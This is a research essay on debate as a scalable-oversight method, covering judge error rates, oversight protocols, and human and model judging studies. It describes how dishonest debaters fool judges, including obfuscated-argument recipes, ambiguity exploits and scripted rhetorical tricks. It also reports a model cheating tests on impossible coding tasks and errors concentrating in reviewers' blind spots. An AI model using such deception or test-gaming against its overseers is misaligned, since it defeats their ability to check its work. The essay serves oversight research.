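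Searching for a winning argument helps a debater only if the argument works again. If the judge's errors are random, an argument that succeeded once in testing still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding next time. The 63% figure applies when the errors are systematic, so that 1 argument in 1,000 reliably fools the judge and the rest never do.

The independence assumption can fail too. Suppose that on 1 question in 1,000 every argument fools the judge, and on the rest none does. A single candidate on a randomly chosen question still has a 0.1% chance of fooling the judge, but drawing 1,000 candidates for that question leaves the attacker's chance at 0.1% instead of raising it to 63%. An attacker who can also choose the question could pick one where the judge is always fooled.

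The candidates' chances may also differ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for a different kind of failure, in which a language model gives harmful replies to a small fraction of requests. If request *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For a given average, uneven chances make this larger. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk frequently comes from the few requests with the highest chances, and that these highest chances grow predictably with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method to forecast the worst of a group of unseen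 requests from a separate evaluation set.

A researcher could apply this to judges by showing each argument to many people, estimating its chance of fooling them, and extrapolating from the highest estimates. That would improve on a single average. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers do not adapt. Their method estimates what happens when someone draws many more arguments of the same kind, but debate training changes the kind of arguments that judges see.

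The two calculations are connected because picking one item out of *N* draws can raise any item's share by at most a factor of *N*. *W* is therefore at most *N*, and the success rate is at most *N*ε, even when the draws are not independent. If a debater can search only by drawing 100 arguments from the distribution the study tested, and the measured error rate is 0.01%, its success rate is at most 1%. A trained debater is not limited in this way, because training may lead it to produce on its first attempt an argument it would previously have produced once in a million attempts.

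### What an honest opponent changes

Both calculations so far leave out the other debater. In a debate, an attack succeeds only if the argument still fools the judge after the opponent has replied. Suppose that 0.1% of arguments fool a judge who hears no reply, and that an honest opponent can correct the judge on nine in ten of those. The attacker's chance per draw falls to 0.01%, so 1,000 draws succeed 9.5% of the time instead of 63%. With 10,000 draws, the chance rises back to 63%. Unless the opponent can answer every misleading argument, the attacker can still win by searching longer. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore has to hold for the arguments that survive such a search, where it is least likely to hold.

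The opponent can also influence which leaf question the judge sees. If Alice's lie forces her to make two false leaf claims and Bob can choose between them, she needs a judge who is wrong about both. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, that happens 1 time in 10,000. But Alice designs the argument and can try to leave only one false claim, as she did with the number 561 in the prime-counting example.

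Letting a debater choose which claim the judge checks can also hurt the honest side. Suppose Alice is honest and her argument rests on 10,000 true leaf claims, and Bob, who is dishonest, picks the one to dispute. A judge who errs on 1% of them would wrongly reject about 100, and Bob has to pick only one of those. The effect of an opponent therefore depends on who chooses the path through the argument, and a study that pits one honest debater against one dishonest debater on short, fixed texts does not measure that effect.

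### A judge who errs in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to build judge error into the debate protocol. The usual theory assumes that the full procedure, with people answering every leaf question, would be safe despite their mistakes. The procedure would therefore have to get around systematic mistakes by finding other questions that avoid them, which Irving considers a lot to ask. He starts instead from a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, and adds an assumption about the mistakes they do make.

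The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Errors in known places are left to other methods. The aim is an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, that experiments can check and that theorists can use in a proof.

In the new protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, who tries to show that it is false, has an extra power. He chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ for rejection. Whenever the human judge is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

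This works because Bob can use his allowance on the questions that people get wrong. If Alice's statement is false and only human error supports it, Bob corrects those answers and her argument fails. If her statement is true, she needs an argument that survives whatever Bob rewrites. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. With limited computing power the result is less clear, since Bob can then use only rules that he can describe efficiently.

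Irving then notes that the post's assumption does not specify μ. Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, almost all from one small corner of the natural distribution. People could then be wrong on nearly every question in debates while being wrong on less than a fraction ε of natural questions. So Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety. In terms of the first calculation, *W* may be 1/ε or more. A developer can always observe the distribution of questions that the trained debaters induce by running them, but may not know the natural distribution. For either distribution, it remains an assumption that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions.

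Bob's rule also has to take some usable form. Written out, it would need an entry for every possible question. Irving proposes to use a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in four steps:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of Bob, which is Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given leaf question, and he returns to the saved state after each answer, so he cannot adjust one answer to fit another.
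3. The protocol draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob sets the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff's rule is consistent because he has no memory between questions, and both debaters can predict it because they move after him. But he has to know what to reject before the debate has shown which questions matter, which Irving thinks could be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree of subclaims might fix this. Irving did not know how to do it, because the judge can face overlapping questions in different branches, so the protocol can't simply divide the rejection allowance among the branches. The check in step 3 also requires sampling questions from μ, which is difficult for a natural distribution that nobody can describe.

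The later paper *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the snapshot idea precise in a simpler setting. Its verifier can return an AI system to an earlier state and ask it something else, so no answer can depend on the other questions. As in the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the verifier checks a few of the claimed human answers at random. In an experiment where a program that recognises digits stood in for the human judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 of the program's answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the rewinding does not reach. The protocol needs no opponent, and it avoids the choice of μ by counting errors as a fraction of the computation's own questions. But it defines a correct answer as whatever the judge returns, so it catches a system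 that misreports people's answers but does not detect mistakes in the answers themselves.

### The halting-oracle objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time writer on AI risk, raised an objection in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. His example replaces the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can decide for every program. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and ε is a fraction of all programs, each counted equally. If Alice cannot prove the answer herself, she has to rely on the oracle. But the oracle answers that bear on her program concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can mark and rewrite all of those answers. Alice then loses even though she is right and the oracle never errs. The argument requires Bob to choose his rule after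 seeing the question, and Dai asked whether he can.

In the snapshot version he does, because the question comes first. The objection also applies to ordinary topics. Suppose a review of one drug depends on people's answers to 600 questions about studies, and these are one hundred-thousandth of the questions people normally answer. If ε is 0.1%, Bob could rewrite all 600 answers and use only 1% of his allowance. The protocol would then accept almost no true claims about the drug, though it would never accept a false one.

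One option is to make Bob choose his rule before he sees the question. The protection against false claims would still hold, because the set of questions that people get wrong does not depend on the topic under debate. Bob could also no longer aim his whole allowance at one drug. But he would have to know every human blind spot in advance, which makes Cliff's problem much worse. The other option is to measure ε over the questions in debates about this drug. At ε = 1%, Bob could then rewrite only 6 of the 600 judgements, and many true claims would survive. But we would have to assume that people are wrong on at most 1% of the questions that trained debaters pick, which is much harder to believe.

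Irving's reply did not address the halting-oracle example, only Dai's separate question of how to choose ε. If larger teams with more expertise and time give better answers, and someone knows μ, he thought that comparing their answers with ordinary ones could help to estimate ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful for the task, then lower it a little. A larger ε gives Bob more room to correct human errors, so this method gives as much protection as the task allows, but it provides no evidence that people's errors fit within that limit. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

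### Mistakes that survive review

The calculations above involve an attacker who searches, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that errors concentrate in reviewers' blind spots even when the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Training rewards work that people approve of, and on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, people can approve of work that is wrong. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be the ones people don't spot. The paper predicts that this will get worse over time.

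A made-up example shows how this can invalidate a measured detection rate. Suppose a system's work contains 90 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 5%. They catch 86% overall. If each round of training removes every kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, then after one round 4.5 obvious and 9.5 subtle mistakes remain on average, and reviewers catch 34% of them. After two rounds they catch 7%. The reviewers are as good as before, and the work has improved, with about 9 mistakes instead of 100. But anyone who relied on the 86% measured before training would greatly overestimate the share of remaining mistakes that reviewers catch.

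In this example the mistakes that reviewers miss also fall, from 14 to about 9. They would increase if subtle mistakes earned more reward than honest work, for instance because a convincing shortcut looks better than admitting that the task is unfinished. As evidence that systems take such shortcuts, the paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. The paper also notes that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so its claim about concentration rests on reasoning about training, not on a measured trend.

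Concentration also affects the independence assumption. The paper notes that AI outputs may be unusually similar because the systems share weights and training data, so a mistake that gets past reviewers once may appear in many places. UK AISI describes human biases as highly correlated across time and judges, so adding judges may not help.

### When the inference holds

A measured error rate is still informative about trained debaters if their questions stay close to the ones in the study. It is enough to limit either *W* or the share of debates that leave the tested mix. If 98% of debates end on questions in the same proportions as the study's and 2% end on any other questions, the error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points, even if the judge gets all of the unfamiliar questions wrong. A developer could enforce such a limit by having the protocol, not the debaters, choose most leaf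 questions at random. This works only for protocols that don't need a debater to point to the flaw.

The alternative is to measure errors directly on the induced distribution, which makes the factor 1 at the time of measurement. The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues depends on judgements that are reliable "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". They exclude questions of value from the system's work and expect people to have less systematic bias on the technical questions that remain. They also continue training during deployment so that the error rate does not drift, and they limit the system to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage. An average over the induced distribution is enough in those settings because the developer does not need every answer to be right, but even an accurately measured average is not enough where one wrong answer could be disastrous.

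A small and complete list of leaf questions also removes the problem. If every debate has to end on one of 500 questions, a researcher can ask 100 people each question, collecting 50,000 answers in all, and find the questions that most people get wrong. A debater who searches the list will then find only questions the researcher has already tested. But the list has to include everything the judge reads, which is rarely possible. In the 2018 digit experiment, the judge saw only six pixels of a 784-pixel image, and there are about 316 trillion ways to choose them. A fixed list of 500 questions is also incomplete if the debaters supply the documents the questions refer to.

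A stable computation can tolerate errors on any of its questions, as long as the fraction of wrong answers stays within its limit. If a review tolerates 5% wrong judgements and people have a natural error rate of 1%, the review is safe as long as people err on its questions at most five times as often as usual. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. This helps against random errors but not against a shared bias.

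In comments on the Alignment Forum, Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full, unaccelerated computation would stay safe under every perturbation of its answers, and the second is whether training by debate produces one of those perturbed versions. Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no" before any debater has been trained.

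## What studies without optimised attacks can show

In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate in ordinary language, so nobody could observe people judging AI debates. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying human judges first, with two people as the debaters, one telling the truth and the other lying, and a third person as the judge. The experimenters would choose questions whose answers they knew and the judge did not, so they could count how often the honest debater won.

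Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers through debate than alone, while a judge who welcomes anything that confirms the bias would reach worse ones, because debaters would learn to confirm it. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people are on.

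The experiments had to show whether the *winning* strategy is honest. If experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experimenters to let debaters practise and keep the ones who win before measuring the judges. Even then, participants might have missed a better dishonest strategy. Irving and Askell worried most about concluding that debate works when it does not. People may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice, and an AI system may have neither handicap.

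Their own pilots showed how much the details of a debate matter. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel from each at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also have caught the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, which is easy when describing a real photograph and hard when inventing one. In another pilot, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding.

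### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Several later studies used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to pick supporting excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question, did better with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their results further.

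Those writers had worked separately, so they had not rebutted each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and kept the best 16 of 32 judges. With excerpts alone, the judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain, the arguments made no difference to how often judges were wrong.

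In both studies the judges could look at the story, but only for a few minutes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from their judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotations from the story, and the judge decided when to end the debate. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, and that answer is right half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time.

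When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

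### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who had prior opinions on the topic, as few people do about an obscure science-fiction story. They used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, and screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, working from sources, argued over each claim for three rounds. Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and among judges with mainstream views it fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. In the 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end.

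Debate also improved calibration, the match between how sure judges are and how often they are right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so even after a debate their stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

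In these experiments the consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge gains nothing by simply believing it. A real supervisor would know that a capable system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, using questions that a model answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's initial answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not significantly more accurate overall.

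The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, and half of them also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to beat simply deferring to the model, which is a harder standard than beating a consultant who is wrong half the time.

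Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the largest of these by number of judges, used ten scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about their topic, and each judged a single debate or consultancy. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The debate improved their answers, but with so few judges the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 percentage points either way, so their final accuracy could still have been no better than chance. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

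Juries did better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, weighted by each juror's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting jurors discuss the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Model judges in the same experiments

Carro and colleagues also tested their debates on AI judges. After the debates, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The larger models already knew many of the facts, which left debate little to add. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. When they instructed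 Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it.

Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 17.7%. Panels that mixed models and simulated personalities showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but forcing three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

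Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic views of their human participants and had it judge the same claims. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time and the people were right 70.1% of the time. But its verdicts in debates matched the people's only about two-thirds of the time, and random guessing would match them half the time. A model judge can therefore be more accurate than people but make different mistakes.

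### How hard the debaters tried

Debaters in these studies made the misleading arguments to persuade, so the arguments were not random. But nobody had trained the debaters against these judges or searched for the arguments that fooled them, so worse arguments were possible. The pressure to win also varied between studies.

| Study | Who argued for the wrong answer | What pushed them to persuade | Judges right after hearing both sides | Comparison |
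|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Paid writers | Bonus for each judge won over | No gain | Story excerpts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Paid writers | Bonus for each judge won over | 72.2% | 74.8% with excerpts only |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Rankings, months of practice, feedback after each debate | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
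| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Written instructions | 70.1% | 60.0% with a consultant |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | A language model | Written instructions | 73% | 75% for the model alone |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Written instructions | 57.6% | 48.8% with a consultant |

Michael and colleagues came closest to what Irving and Askell had asked for, since the same people argued against each other for months and learned from their losses. The researchers still acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and that the high accuracy in their study may partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest debaters. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters did not know what their judge believed and had to keep to one coherent position throughout. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average-case robustness, not worst-case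 robustness.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a mild form of selection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each debater produced 16 candidate arguments and used the best. By the earlier calculation, this can make any given argument at most 16 times as common as it would be without selection.

Weak lying also makes judges look better. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants ended with the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a competent liar or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

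### An inference that works in one direction

The average judge error over any group of dishonest strategies cannot be higher than the error under the worst of them. A measured error rate is therefore a lower bound on worst-case error, apart from sampling noise. If ordinary lies from an untrained model push error above the limit in a worst-case claim, the claim is false, because a trained debater could use the same lies. Low measured error is equally consistent with a judge having no serious weakness or having one that nobody has tried to exploit.

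The judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates were wrong 29.9% of the time. This refutes any claim that such judges, with GPT-4o arguing the honest side, would decide at least 80% of such debates correctly no matter what the opponent did. It doesn't refute the debate theorems, most of which concern leaf questions.

A wrong verdict may also be the honest debater's fault. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that their judges got wrong, about two dozen in all, and often assigned several causes to the same one. In 46% of them the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, in 29% the dishonest debater played on a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. A stronger honest debater might have prevented the mistakes that came from missing evidence, so they are a poor measure of the judge. But a judge who misses a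 clear argument would probably also miss it if a trained system made it.

Irving and Askell expected negative results to be more trustworthy than positive ones, because they thought alignment would get harder as systems became more capable. They also hoped that relative results would carry over to future systems better than absolute ones. An experiment may predict a protocol's accuracy poorly but still show correctly that the protocol beats another.

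Debate clearly beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but the two performed about equally when GPT-4 did. Debate's lead with human debaters is encouraging because future systems should be skilled too, but two levels of skill are not enough to establish a trend. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the 9-point gap in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could be due to chance, although only the debate group improved significantly. A protocol that beats consultancy can still be too unreliable to train on.

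These studies are better suited to finding biases. If judges show a bias when nobody is trying to exploit it, a trained debater should find it easily. Overconfidence is a recurring bias. In the human debates studied by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time. A developer could improve the training signal by discarding unsure verdicts, but many of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

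### Failures too rare to appear

In comments on the Alignment Forum, Irving said that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The human debates run by Michael and colleagues lasted 2.7 rounds on average, which left little room to build the long chain of subclaims that an obfuscated argument needs.

For systematic errors, the number of different arguments matters more than the number of judges. Recchia and colleagues planned their second study to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 4 questions out of 48. It collected about 5,100 final answers, but to only 48 questions, each with one answer from the model. If 1 question in 100 came with an answer that reliably fools people, a random set of 48 would have a 62% chance of containing none, and recruiting another thousand participants would not change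 that. For a set of 121, the number of claims Rahman and colleagues used, the chance would be 30%.

If a rare failure did turn up, it would be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. In the debates studied by Michael and colleagues, one more wrong verdict would have looked like the other two dozen. Perfect scores can also mislead. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, but a judge with a true error rate of 8% would do that about 5% of the time, and these two were identified as the best only after the results were known.

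Larger samples are expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research. At that price, the 24,500 judgements without a mistake needed to show that the error rate is below 1 in 8,192 would cost about $430,000, though leaf questions might take less time.

The earlier human experiments at OpenAI did uncover serious failures. *Cognitive Science*, a page of UK AISI's research agenda, reports that dishonest debaters won with ambiguous language as well as with obfuscated arguments. The researchers then proposed *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question an earlier saved state of its opponent, so that the opponent cannot later shift the meaning of a claim. Cross-examination is hard to reproduce with people, who can't return to an earlier state of mind, and Michael and colleagues did not use it. The page also lists two experiments still to be done, a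 test of prover-estimator debate with human participants and a study of how small changes in human answers affect a protocol's result.

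## What happened when arguments were built to mislead human judges

Four projects put more work into persuasion than the studies described so far. At OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, people searched by hand for dishonest strategies that would win. In three later projects, language models wrote the arguments. One scripted rhetorical tricks, one picked the most persuasive of several drafts, and one used the strongest optimisation of the three, training a model on a stand-in for human approval.

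### The OpenAI debates

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving looked for debate rules that would withstand the most devious dishonest strategies it could devise. This was the earliest *red-team test* of debate judges, a study in which an attacker searches for arguments that make the judge choose the wrong answer. The team used short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

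The team originally planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare the averages with baselines. They dropped this plan, partly because debates still failed when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Instead, they ran debates among themselves, worked out how the dishonest side was winning, and changed the rules. At one stage they let the dishonest player choose which disputed claim the debate would pursue, to make the test harder for the honest player.

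Barnes and Christiano list the weaknesses they dealt with and the rule that answered each one.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Each round pursues one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Make claims that are all true but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
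| Give a word whichever meaning suits the current challenge | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Lead the debate back to the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a little of the debater's score |
| Overstate how certain a claim is | Scores reward accurate probabilities |
| Build a long argument whose flaw nobody can find | None |

A debate about prime numbers gives a simple example of how a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity. The debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater challenges the first half, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each reply is right on some reading of "between", and the debate pursues only one of them. Under cross-examination, the honest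 debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved before the challenge, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second subclaim is false. If it does, 5 has been counted twice. A similar ambiguity arose in the physics debates, where "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. With human debaters, the team relied on good faith. When an answer surprised the opponent, the two debaters replayed the debate from that point.

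The rule about probabilities is meant to stop a debater from winning by overstating confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower.

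No rule stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one. The attacker picks a subclaim related to the answer it has to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure many times, which leaves false assumptions scattered through the argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. In one debate, Barnes played both sides and was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle (which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure) was wrong, but could not find the mistake.

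Making the honest case was also difficult. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the problems, and each reached about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the ends of the branches, the two debaters disagreed by very little, at most about 96% against nearly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

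This search produced a list of winning strategies rather than an error rate. The list was more useful because it showed which rules to change. However, only a few people did the search, and they covered one kind of question. The team expected to remain unsure whether even rules that passed the search would work against debaters more skilled than any human.

### Scripted tricks in detective debates

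Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each debate had six turns, which were two accounts of the facts, two arguments and two rebuttals. The researchers then regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal so that they used one of four tricks:

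- *anchoring*, which exploits the pull of whatever a judge hears first;
- extra length;
- logical fallacies, such as the false dilemma;
- professional-sounding jargon that adds no information.

Each of the four tricks was applied in two versions to both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. With one unaltered debate for each of the four stories, that makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Because the tricks supported the true accusation as often as the false one, their effect can be separated from the effect of being right.

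Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Using a trick raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side with an even chance would win about 59% of the time with a trick. The estimates for single tricks ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance, so the study shows that rhetoric moved these judges but not which kind moved them most.

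These judges were close to guessing, and manipulation has its largest effect on someone who is undecided. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues used, a shift of this size multiplies the odds of choosing the manipulated side by about 1.4. If the same ratio applied to more accurate judges, an error rate of 5% would rise to about 7%, and a rate of 1% would rise to about 1.4%. It is a guess that the ratio carries over to easier questions, but if it does, mild tricks of this kind would do limited damage to a judge who is already reliable.

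Two features of the design bias the 8.6-point figure in opposite directions. The first is screening by language models. A manipulated debate passed only if at least one of six models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, compared with the untouched version. If models and people share weaknesses, this screening makes the tricks look stronger than a random sample would.

Second, the attacker had little freedom. Each debate used one scripted trick, the debaters could not invent facts, and human verdicts were never used to revise the arguments. The study therefore tested a selected attack, which is far from a worst-case one. Liu and colleagues say that they did not study whether models would learn such strategies in training, and that they did not tailor the tricks to individual judges.

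The honest side also had a disadvantage that a real debater would not have, because the researchers regenerated only the manipulated side's turns. The honest side's rebuttals still answered the original argument, so they could not point out the false dilemma or empty jargon that had replaced it. The study measures how judges respond to rhetoric inside a debate, but hardly tests whether an opponent can expose it.

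Speaking order, which the researchers had not set out to manipulate, had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They also chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Training could exploit a preference for the first speaker if the protocol let a debater influence the order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. With only two stories in each group, the groups may also have differed in difficulty.

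Few participants noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 30% correctly identified the manipulated side and 11% identified the type of trick. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have protected them. But because the questions came after the verdict, people who had already decided against a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

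### Making both debaters more persuasive

The most favorable result for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which Khan and colleagues made the debaters on both sides more persuasive and measured which side gained. The questions were about QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only those quotations. Debates ran for three rounds with at most 150 words per argument.

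To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several arguments and used another model to choose the one most likely to convince a judge. In some versions, a model also criticised a draft so that the debater could revise it. Neither method used the correct answers, which would also be unavailable in debate training.

Twenty debaters competed in a tournament and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. A debater rated *L* points above its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*L*/400)), so a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Each debater got one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Judge accuracy depends on the gap between these two ratings, which greater persuasiveness could widen, narrow or leave unchanged. In the tournament, the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters, and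 judges who watched two copies of a more persuasive debater were more accurate.

The pattern reversed when a single consultant argued without an opponent. With the same questions, quotation tool and method of selecting arguments, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because the selection helped consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that an opponent changes the effect of persuasion, and it directly supports the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

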